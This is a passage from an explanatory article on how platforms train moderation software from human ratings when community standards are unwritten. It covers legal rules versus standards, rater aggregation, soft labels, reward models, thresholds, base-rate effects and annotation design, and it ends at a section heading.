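# Learning content moderation from human ratings when the standards are unwritten

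## What is content moderation when the standard is not written down?

Content moderation is deciding what happens to posts on a social media platform or in an online community. A moderator can leave a post up, attach a warning label, show it to fewer people or remove it. Each decision applies a community standard, which is whatever the community or platform treats as acceptable. Large platforms put part of their standard into a written policy, but much of the rest exists only as habit, which regular members learn by seeing which posts moderators remove and which they leave up. Engineers can train software to apply an unwritten standard by giving it many posts together with people's judgements of them.

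### Who decides

Platforms employ staff to write policies and settle difficult cases, and they pay outside firms for routine reviewing. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has paid moderators from companies such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Other moderators are volunteers, who number in the millions worldwide according to Gilbert's *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026). Gilbert moderates AskHistorians, a community on the discussion site Reddit where experts answer questions about history.

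Software makes a large share of the decisions, chiefly because there are too many items for people to review. In one quarter of 2025, people produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A reviewer who judged one item every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would get through fewer than 200,000 in a quarter, so each hundred billion items would need about half a million reviewers. Meta estimates that it wrongly removes under 0.1% of everything produced, meaning posts that its standard allows, which could still mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals per hundred billion items.

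Meta (2026) gave other reasons when it announced in March that software would take over more of its enforcement. The newer systems work in the languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. They can also handle repetitive reviews of graphic material, and areas such as drug sales where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals by users whose accounts Meta has disabled.

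Platforms have shifted quickly to automated moderation. In April 2020, when they were rapidly adopting it at the start of the pandemic, York and McSherry (2020) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* that it should end with the emergency. Six years later they published *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026). By June 2026 AI did half of Meta's content review, according to company figures reported by Axios and cited by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta wants the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. TikTok is also cutting moderators, as Elton (2026) reported in November in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour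 of AI*.

People disagree about whether the software decides well. Meta says its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people do and find 10% more of the real violations. Its own employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). These claims could both be true, since an average can improve while the subtle cases get worse. Mistakes are also hard to count, because somebody must already know the correct answers, and people argue about what the correct answer is for a subtle post.

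### One comment, three forums

In an invented example, a member of a cycling forum posts that he got lost on a route he designed himself. A woman who has ridden with him for ten years replies, "You absolute idiot. Never change." They both understand this as affection, but a stranger who sees only the reply would take it as an insult. A moderator has to decide whether it should stay up.

Suppose a forum has no written rule about insults. Over the years, its moderator has deleted a few vicious posts and left a lot of teasing alone. A newcomer can't look up where he draws the line, because the standard exists only in his past decisions. For a comment unlike any he has dealt with, there may not be a standard yet.

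Now suppose the forum does have a rule, "Be civil". Two moderators could accept it and still disagree about the reply. One might remove it because "idiot" is an uncivil word, while the other might keep it because friends are allowed to talk like friends. AskHistorians has a similarly broad rule. Gilbert explains that answers there must be in-depth and comprehensive, and the moderators remove one-line answers, jokes, bare links and suggestions to "just google it". Those cases are easy to judge, but it is much harder to tell whether four decent paragraphs that skip an important debate among historians are "in-depth", so the moderators have to rely on their own sense of a good answer.

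In the third version, the forum's policy forbids all personal insults, yet its moderators have let regulars tease each other for years. The reply breaks the written rule, but in practice the moderators would leave it up. Practice and policy can also diverge unintentionally inside a large company. Meta estimates how common violations are by labelling samples of content. In late 2025, its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organised their work, and did not cite a policy change. The reviewers seem to have started counting as violations some posts that they would have passed a few months earlier.

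This distinction affects how software can learn the standard. On the forum without a rule, it can learn only from examples. On the forum whose rule is "Be civil", examples fill in what the rule leaves open. On the third forum, examples contradict the written policy, so software trained on past removals would leave up a reply that software following the policy would delete. No number of examples can settle which outcome is right for the forum.

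### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers have long distinguished rules, such as a 50 mph speed limit or a ban on listed insults, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed or to be civil. (This legal sense of "standard" is narrower than the one in "community standard", which covers anything a community treats as acceptable, precise or vague.) Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that the two differ in when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge gives a standard its content afterwards, by applying it to what somebody did. He treats how detailed a law is as a separate matter. A ten-page policy can still be a standard if every decision under it depends on what counts as "inappropriate".

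In Kaplow's analysis, rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people working out what is allowed and for the officials who must decide. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires. By this reasoning, a platform with billions of posts should prefer rules, because it writes each rule once and applies it many times. But rules give the wrong result in some edge cases. For example, a ban on the word "idiot" catches the cyclist's friend but misses a cruel remark in polite language.

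Software trained on examples upsets the calculation. Once someone has trained it, applying even a vague standard to one more post costs very little. Its content is also in place before the post arrives, as with a rule. But a user cannot look it up, so the advantage that Kaplow finds in rules, that people can consult them and adjust, largely disappears. (Whether anyone may fairly hold users to such a standard is a question of legitimacy, and a separate one.)

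American judges faced the problem of an undefinable standard in obscenity law. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution does not protect obscene material, and made the test depend on how the average person, "applying contemporary community standards", would see the work. The idea behind "community standards" goes back to Judge Learned Hand, who proposed in 1913 that "obscene" should mark the point a community had reached in its "compromise between candor and shame". Hand accepted that the meaning would shift as manners changed. Examples also reflect the manners of their time, so software trained on ten-year-old judgements will apply the standards of a decade ago.

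The best-known description of an unwritten standard comes from the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). Ohio had convicted a man for exhibiting a French film, *The Lovers*, almost entirely because of one love scene near the end. The Court reversed the conviction. Justice Potter Stewart, concurring, thought the criminal law could apply only to "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the term and doubted he ever could. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and he concluded that this film did not qualify. Chief Justice Earl Warren, dissenting, asked who could define "hard-core pornography" any more clearly than "obscenity".

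Stewart's remark implies that a person can sort cases without being able to state the principle. That is easy to accept, but other people may sort the same cases differently, as his colleagues did. For years no majority of the Court could agree on a test, so it reversed convictions whenever at least five justices, each applying their own test, found the material protected. It disposed of thirty-one cases this way. In machine learning terms, the justices were raters, people who judge items to produce data, and the Court went by the majority label, the verdict most of them chose. The outcomes were clear enough, but a bookseller could learn little from them about what would be legal to sell in the future.

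A majority finally agreed on a test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), a case about sexually explicit advertising brochures that a restaurant manager and his mother had opened in their mail. The test has three parts:

- whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to "prurient" interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex;
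- whether it shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines;
- whether the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

This test is partly a rule, because it requires state law to define the conduct, but it leaves the rest to a jury applying community standards. The majority treated prurience and offensiveness as essentially questions of fact, and accepted that different juries might reach different conclusions about the same material. At the trial, the prosecution's expert on California's standards was a police officer who had tried to measure these unwritten standards through a statewide survey.

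Supreme Court justices have disagreed about whose standard should apply. In *Jacobellis*, Justice William Brennan argued for a national standard, because a conviction in one town would deter sellers from offering the material in towns that tolerated it. The majority in *Miller* replied that the country was too big and diverse for a single formula, and that a national standard would also suppress material in places that tolerated it. Platforms face the same choice between one standard for everybody and a standard for each community. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in *Miller*, made the more basic objection that the decision would allow people to be imprisoned under standards that had never before been part of any law. Deleting a comment is much less serious than imprisoning someone, but trained software applies what it has learned to millions of people who may never find out what that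 was, whereas a jury hears argument about one defendant and is instructed on the law by a judge.

### Learning from examples

The case for using examples depends on people having Stewart's ability to recognize something without defining it. The volunteer who runs the cycling forum might be unable to write a rule that separates friendly abuse from real abuse, because the answer depends on who is speaking, to whom, and after what history. But if he were shown a hundred particular replies, he could probably judge most of them quickly. If his answers follow a pattern, software may be able to learn it without anyone stating it. The software may find little to learn if his answers depend on his mood or on information it doesn't have, such as ten years of shared rides.

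Such examples come from three sources. A company can pay raters to judge individual posts. It can also use records of what moderators have removed. For example, the language models Meta has used for moderation learned partly from human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Or it can use community members' upvotes and downvotes on posts.

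These sources record different things. A paid rater gives an opinion because someone asked for it, often about strangers in a community the rater has never visited. A removal is a real decision, but a post that is still up may simply have escaped notice. Votes mix approval with exposure. On Reddit a post gathers more upvotes the longer it is up, so the system favours early posts over good ones, as Gilbert complains, and the AskHistorians moderators delete quick answers partly to counteract this. Software trained on that community's votes and software trained on its removals could therefore learn quite different ideas of a good answer. (What researchers have recovered from Reddit's removals and votes is a subject of its own.)

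### Labels, scores and how to grade them

A label is the judgement attached to a post in a dataset, such as "toxic" or "remove". "Toxic" loosely means rude or hostile, but different datasets define it differently. If five raters see the cyclist's reply and three call it toxic, the majority label is "toxic". To preserve the split, one can instead store a soft label, which is the share of raters who chose the label, here 0.6.

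A classifier is a model that gives a post a score or a category. After training on many labelled comments, it might give the reply a 0.7 probability of breaking the standard. The platform must still choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. The reply would be removed at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8. Many newer systems use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. A prompted model gets instructions in ordinary words, such as the forum's policy, and no further training. A fine-tuned model is trained further on examples of the task.

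Researchers grade these systems on posts that already have labels, and simple accuracy is a poor grade when violations are rare. If 50 comments in 1,000 break the standard, a classifier that never flags anything is right 95% of the time and useless. F1 corrects for this. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are violations, with recall, the share of violations that the classifier flags:

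F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a classifier flags 60 of the 1,000 comments and 40 of those are among the 50 violations, its precision is 40/60, or 0.67. Its recall is 40/50, or 0.8, and its F1 is about 0.73. The classifier that flags nothing finds no violations, so its F1 is 0.

F1 depends on where the platform sets the threshold, but AUROC, the other common measure, does not. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen violating post a higher score than a randomly chosen permitted one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.9 means the classifier ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly, and 1 means it ranks them all correctly.

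Both grades are calculated as if the labels were correct. If the dataset holds the majority label for the cyclist's reply, a classifier that leaves the reply up loses marks, even though two of the five raters and both of the friends would also have left it up.

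## How do human ratings become a moderation decision?

Engineers turn ratings into decisions in six steps. They choose posts, collect ratings of them, combine each post's ratings into a training label, train a classifier, set a threshold for its scores, and choose an action, such as removal, for posts that cross it. A choice at any step can change what happens to a disputed post, even if every rater's opinion stays the same.

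### Choosing posts and collecting ratings

Violations are rare, so a random sample contains few of them. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The 20,000 tweets from Kenya included only 31 hateful ones, far too few to train a classifier.

Researchers often get around this by searching for posts that contain known hate words. They find more violations for the same money, but *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that a dataset built only this way leaves out hate expressed without those words. A classifier could do well on it by learning little more than the word list.

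Several raters then judge each post, usually three or five. That is enough for obvious cases but not for disputed ones. Suppose 60% of potential raters would call a post toxic. A majority of five raters picked at random would call it "not toxic" 32% of the time. Using 25 raters would reduce this to 15%, but would cost five times as much.

### Combining the ratings

If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, its majority label is 1 and its soft label is 0.6. When there are more than two categories, a soft label lists the share of raters who chose each one. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a dataset in which three raters sort each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two choose hate speech and one chooses offensive, the shares are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

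Both kinds of label count every rater equally, although some raters are careless. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct answers. It works in a loop:

1. For each post, take the share of raters who called it toxic as a first guess at the probability that it is toxic.
2. Use those guesses to estimate how often each rater flags toxic posts and how often they flag harmless ones.
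3. Recalculate each post's probability, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose two careless raters flag a comment as toxic and a careful one does not. The careless raters each flag 60% of toxic comments and 30% of harmless ones, while the careful rater flags 95% and 5%. If the comment is toxic, the chance of these three ratings is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.018. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.086. So if half of all comments are toxic, the probability that this one is toxic is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.086), about 17%, and the careful rater outweighs the other two.

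The method assumes that each post has one true label and that raters make their mistakes independently. According to *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), the method is designed to explain away the inconsistencies of individual raters. A platform wants this if the inconsistencies are mistakes. But the method measures a rater's reliability only by weighted agreement with the other raters. It will therefore discount the ratings of someone who always reads "You absolute idiot" as affection when most raters do not, however carefully that person made them.

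### Majority and soft labels in training

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For a score q and a label p, it is

loss = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

For the comment that six of ten raters called toxic, the majority label makes p equal to 1, so the loss is just −log q. With the soft label it is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). Using natural logarithms, this gives:

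| Classifier's score q | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1, but with the soft label it is lowest at 0.6. A score of 0.99 then gives a high loss because four raters disagreed.

A real classifier learns from many similar comments at once, and their majority labels will not all match. If 60% of potential raters object to a certain kind of comment, majorities of five will label about 68% of such comments toxic, and training will move the score towards 0.68. With 25 raters per comment, it will move towards 0.85. So with majority labels, using more raters pushes the scores of disputed comments closer to 0 or 1, whereas soft labels average 0.6 however many raters there are.

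Engineers can also get the effect of soft labels by picking one rater's answer at random each time a comment comes up in training. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows the two procedures minimise the same loss on average. By the same logic, a platform that can afford only one rating per comment could still learn how people divide over a type of comment if it has many comments of that type.

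*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared soft labels with majority labels on three datasets where raters often disagree: one about politeness, one about whether one sentence follows from another, and one of ambiguous photographs. As expected from the arithmetic, soft labels brought the predictions closer to how the raters had divided, by 32% on average. Accuracy at predicting the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence task and did not change significantly on the other two. None of the datasets came from moderation, though judging politeness is a similar task.

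There may be a simpler way to get most of the benefit. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) took a cyberbullying model trained on majority labels and rescaled its scores using a formula with 12 adjustable numbers. On one measure, the distance between the model's predictions and the share of raters who chose each label fell from 0.294 to 0.144. Adding training on soft labels reduced it only a little further, to 0.137. But the researchers fitted the formula to those shares, so a platform using this method must keep the individual ratings for at least some of its posts.

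### What Twitter found

Twitter tested these methods on its own moderation data. In *Can we get smarter than majority vote?*, Shin and Schoenauer Sebag (2022) trained classifiers to find "marginally abusive" tweets, which a platform might leave up but stop recommending to people who don't follow the author. The data included about 380,000 tweets and 1.9 million ratings, with a median of five raters per tweet. They fine-tuned the same language model, BERT, on each kind of label and tested each version on a random sample of tweets.

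The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the classifier's precision averaged over every level of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing would score about 0.025 here, because 2.5% of the test ratings were positive.

| How they combined the ratings | Hard labels (0 or 1) | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Counting raters equally | 0.6811 | 0.6832 |
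| Dawid-Skene | 0.6825 | 0.6837 |

The gaps in the table are all smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 0.005 when the researchers repeated the training three times from different random starting points. On average, the majority-vote classifier and the Dawid-Skene classifier both scored 0.689. Shin and Schoenauer Sebag still recommend soft labels, which improved this score for all four ways of combining ratings that they tried. Two other methods that estimate raters' reliability did significantly worse than majority vote, perhaps because errors in the estimates outweighed the benefit of having them. Models that predict each rater's answer separately also did not beat majority vote.

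The individual ratings may still be useful. There was so much Twitter data that training on 80% of it worked about as well as training on all of it, which left little room for a better method to improve the results. More importantly, the test used majority votes as the correct answers, so a classifier got no extra credit for correctly predicting a 60/40 split. The study shows that majority labels are good enough for predicting what the majority of raters will say, which is a narrower question than whether a post should stay up.

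Collecting better ratings may help more than improving the formula that combines them. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023), which used data on vaccine hesitancy, Dawid-Skene labels gave an F1 of 0.717 and ordinary soft labels 0.710. Adding raters' reports of their own confidence raised the soft-label F1 to 0.737.

### Learning from comparisons

Raters can also compare two items. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) describes how Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the toxicity classifier Perspective API, asked raters which of two comments was more harmful by their own notion of toxicity. Each answer gives a preference pair, a record of which item the rater chose. Raters could also compare two possible actions on one comment, or two chatbot answers.

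To learn from preference pairs, engineers usually fit a reward model, which gives every item a score r. They connect the scores to the choices with a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns any number into a probability. If a and b have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers a is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if a's score is 1 point higher and 88% if it is 2 points higher.

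Fitting r is much like training a classifier. For each recorded pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), so training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, with the largest updates coming from pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The scoring function r is usually a language model modified to output a number, so it can score items that nobody has compared.

A reward model's predicted choices depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A platform can therefore use the model to put the worst comments at the top of a review queue, but it can't determine from the scores alone where acceptable comments end. To find that point, somebody still has to judge some comments one at a time.

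Reward models are best known for their use in training chatbots. Developers have the chatbot produce answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot to favour high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its original behaviour. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the adjusted chatbot would ideally give each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score. The developers choose β, which sets how strongly the scores count. If β is large, a small gap in scores can make the chatbot almost certain to give the higher-scoring answer.

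### When raters judge by different criteria

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when that assumption is false. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is not part of the model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion they applied. They proved that a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

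Suppose raters compare three ways of handling a borderline post. For 55% of them, the best choice is to leave it up, followed by labelling it and then removing it. The other 45% put labelling first, then removal, and leaving it up last. Their win rates are:

| Option | Against "leave up" | Against "label" | Against "remove" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave up | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Label | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
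| Remove | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

"Leave up" would win a head-to-head vote against either rival by 55 to 45. But "label" gets the most votes in total across all pairings, and the fitted model ranks it first. With unlimited data, the model scores "label" 0.53 points above "leave up", and "leave up" 0.99 points above "remove". It therefore predicts that 63% of raters prefer labelling the post to leaving it up, when only 45% do.

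This happens because no three scores can reproduce all the win rates in the table. The loss is lowest when each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual ones. For "label", the predicted rates are 0.63 and 0.82 and the actual rates are 0.45 and 1.00, so both pairs add up to 1.45. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their totals.

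If developers then trained a language model to choose among the three actions, with β set to 5, its odds of choosing "label" over "leave up" would rise about 14-fold.

Whether this outcome is bad depends on what the platform wants. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. Here, every rater puts "label" first or second, while 45% put "leave up" last, so labelling is a reasonable compromise. However, Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other head to head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats as a known failure of the rule. A platform could defend either outcome, but it should know that its training method determines which one it gets.

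The outcome is also fragile. If the raters had not been shown removal as an option, "leave up" would have won by 55 to 45. It would also win if the platform took a majority vote on each pair of options before fitting the model, a common practice according to Halpern and colleagues, because the model would then rank options by how many of those votes they win. The 55% who prefer "leave up" could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer removal to labelling, which would change the totals to 1.10 for "leave up", 1.00 for "remove" and 0.90 for "label".

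Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour other content, even though the poorer students lose far more than the others gain. The researchers proved that no method can always identify the option with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone. Moderation has the same problem when a joke mildly amuses many people and badly hurts a few.

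The Borda result assumes unlimited data, raters who see every pair equally often, and a model that can give each option any score. Real reward models must score millions of items with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with such limits can rank b above a even when every rater prefers a.

Still, pooling criteria affects results in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the comparisons were about which chatbot answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on only the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 4% of the time, while one trained on both halves did so 25% of the time. A moderation dataset would have the same defect if some raters had judged whether comments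 were rude and others whether they should be removed.

### From a score to an action

A threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, sets this out as a comparison of expected costs. If p is the probability that a comment breaks the standard, leaving it up costs p × (the cost of a miss) on average, and removing it costs (1 − p) × (the cost of a wrongful removal). Removal is the cheaper choice when p is above

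threshold = cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a miss)

A platform that considers a missed violation five times as bad as a wrongful removal should remove a post when the estimated probability that it is a violation exceeds 0.17. The threshold rises to 0.83 if the platform considers a wrongful removal five times as bad as a miss.

A third option is to send the comment to a human reviewer. Suppose a platform assigns a penalty of 5 to a wrongful removal, 1 to a miss and 0.5 to a human review. A classifier trained on soft labels gives a score of 0.6 to the comment that six of ten raters called toxic. The average penalty would be 0.6 for leaving it up and 2 for removing it, so the platform should send it for review. If a classifier trained on majority labels gives the same comment 0.99, the average penalty for removal is only 0.05 by that score, and the software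 deletes the comment without review. The choice of labels can therefore change the decision, even though it made almost no difference to Twitter's test scores.

Yadav cautions that if raters are split over values, 0.6 is not the probability that the comment is "really" toxic. The calculation then finds the policy with the lowest loss for that group of raters, and different raters would give a different answer.

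These calculations only work if the classifier is calibrated, which means that about 70% of the comments it scores at 0.7 are violations. Many classifiers are not calibrated. Yadav audited an inexpensive commercial model on 142,658 public comments, each labeled with the share of raters who had called it toxic. For comments the model scored at 0.97, that share averaged only 49%. On a random sample of comments, the typical gap between the model's score and the share of raters was 0.33, and rescaling the scores reduced it to 0.13.

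Temperature scaling, a popular way to rescale scores, divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, which pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), it cut the calibration error of six language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But it never moves a score across 0.5 or changes the order of the comments, so a platform that acts at 0.5 would make the same mistakes as before. It does help a platform that calculates its threshold from how harmful each kind of mistake is, because the formula treats a score of 0.83 as an 83% probability, which is roughly true after rescaling.

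A classifier trained on posts chosen to be rich in violations also tends to score ordinary posts too high. In Twitter's training set, 9.3% of the tweets were violations, compared with 2.5% in the random test sample. If the training tweets were otherwise typical, engineers can correct the scores by multiplying the odds of a violation by about a quarter, which turns a score of 0.5 into 0.2. If they found the extra violations by searching for hate words, no simple correction will work, because those violations differ from the ones in ordinary traffic.

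### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good classifier's flags are often wrong when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of a million posts violate the standard, and a classifier catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of permitted posts. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 violations and also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 permitted posts. Only about 31% of the 28,800 posts it flags are violations.

Researchers often test classifiers on balanced datasets, in which half the posts are violations. On such a dataset, the same classifier looks excellent, with 98% of its flags correct and an F1 of 0.94. Its F1 on the million posts is 0.46 because they include 99 permitted posts for every violation, instead of one, and each permitted post has a 2% chance of being falsely flagged.

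| Share of posts that violate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

A classifier can have a high AUROC and still have low precision when violations are rare, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common violations are. Twitter's majority-vote classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.69.

*Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (2018) reported that 82% of its system's flags were correct on a test balanced between hateful and safe tweets, but warned that real traffic might contain thousands of safe tweets for every hateful one. At a thousand to one, with the same error rates, fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

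In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues measured the drop directly by running publicly available hate speech classifiers on three kinds of test data. Average precision, essentially the measure Twitter used, was 87.2% on short sentences written to probe known difficulties, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The rarity of hate caused part of the drop, but the classifiers also often confused hate with ordinary rudeness, which is much more common, and the academic datasets contained too little of the political hate that was widespread on Twitter. Some of the estimates rest on very few hateful tweets. Twitter's own result of 0.69, on a different and somewhat more common kind of violation, suggests that a platform can do much better by training on ratings of its own posts.

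The ranking of two systems can reverse when harmful posts are rare. In Hu's balanced test of small open models, Gemma-2-9B was right 83% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 68%. Gemma missed far fewer harmful items, but it flagged 27% of the harmless ones, compared with 10% for OLMo. If only 1% of posts were harmful, Gemma would misclassify about 27% of all posts and OLMo about 10%, while a system that never flagged anything would misclassify 1%.

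By that count, the classifier in the million-post example is also worse than doing nothing, with 20,800 mistakes instead of 10,000. Deleting everything it flags is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 2.2 times as bad as a wrongful removal, because it wrongly removes 2.2 posts for every violation it catches. The platform could raise the threshold instead, but in practice that also lets more violations through. For 90% of its flags to be correct while it still caught 90% of violations, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only 0.1% of permitted posts, a twentieth of the original rate.

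People could instead check the flags. At ten seconds each, 28,800 flags would take 80 hours, or ten reviewers working for a day, which is manageable. Weaker classifiers make review much harder. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that to catch more than 80% of hateful tweets with the best public classifiers, people would have to review at least 10% of everything posted, which for English alone was 5.1 million tweets a day.

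## Does the question put to raters change the standard a model learns?

The wording of a rating question can change which posts a classifier flags, even if the posts, the raters and the training method stay the same. A company could show raters the cyclist's "You absolute idiot. Never change" and ask whether it is rude, whether they personally mind it, whether it breaks a rule against insults, or whether a moderator should delete it. One person could sensibly answer yes, no, yes and no. A dataset might store any of these answers under the label "toxic", and an engineer who downloads it could not tell from the label which question the raters answered.

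### Opinions and rules

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive ratings, which give the rater's own view, from prescriptive ratings, which apply a rule that the dataset's creators have written down. Researchers studying how beliefs about hate speech vary need descriptive ratings, while a company that wants software to enforce its written policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind better in general, but they argue that a dataset's creators should choose one and say which they chose.

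Whether a dataset is descriptive or prescriptive determines what disagreement between raters means. If six of ten raters call a post hateful in a descriptive dataset, the soft label of 0.6 describes people's opinions. Some raters may have misread the post, but there is no correct answer to check them against. In a prescriptive dataset, the same split means that some raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines don't settle the case, and the creators should retrain the raters or rewrite the guidelines. Majority votes and the Dawid-Skene method suit prescriptive ratings, but with descriptive ratings they remove the minority opinions that the dataset was supposed to record.

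Descriptive and prescriptive rating both take a lot of work to do well. A descriptive dataset is a sort of opinion survey, and representing a population properly would take dozens or hundreds of raters per post. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that recruited 641 raters, but for only 15 posts. Prescriptive rating requires guidelines that cover almost every case and raters who have time to learn them. The Facebook guidelines that a whistleblower leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. But outsiders can read such guidelines and object to them, which is much harder with a standard that exists only in labels.

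Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20, and every group judged the same 200 tweets. The table shows how often pairs of raters agreed, along with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
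|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking about "criteria" did not by itself make raters agree more. Raters who had only a short definition agreed as little as those who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups tended to split over the same posts. The raters with the definition probably filled its gaps with their own opinions. A forum that asked raters to apply "Be civil" would probably likewise collect their opinions about civility. However, the experiment measured consistency, and 20 people can consistently apply guidelines that the community would reject.

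A community with an unwritten standard has no guidelines to give raters, and its moderators may be unable to write any. It can instead ask people who know the community to judge each post as its moderators would. These raters are neither reporting their own taste nor applying a written rule, so their disagreements are harder to interpret. They may understand the standard differently, or the community may never have settled the point.

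### Datasets that mix the two

Many datasets were built without a clear choice. Röttger and colleagues call the result an "undesirable middle ground", because the labels neither survey people's opinions in a usable way nor apply one rule consistently. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, found the same problem when they reviewed English hate speech datasets. Most of these exist to train classifiers that answer yes or no, so they ought to be prescriptive, but many use definitions vague enough to let in the raters' own views. For example, the creators of one well-known collection of tweets did not define which groups could be targets of hate speech. (Röttger and colleagues took their 200 tweets from this collection.)

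Suppose ten raters see a crude joke about men, and six call it hate speech. The other four may dislike the joke just as much but believe that only attacks on less powerful groups count, or they may share the majority's definition but find the joke harmless. Those four give the same label in either case. A classifier trained on many such labels will learn a blend of definitions, and the platform that uses it will enforce a standard that nobody chose.

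Khurana and colleagues recommend deciding five things before collecting ratings: which groups can be targets, whether attacks on a dominant group count, whether it matters who is speaking, what sort of negative reference to the group is required, and what consequences the post might have. A researcher can deliberately leave one open to study how people differ on it. Some evidence suggests that firmer instructions help. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, Hou (2024) relabelled offensive language under prescriptive instructions, and people's labels then matched those of language models more closely than in the original descriptive datasets.

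### Asking about facts and asking about violations

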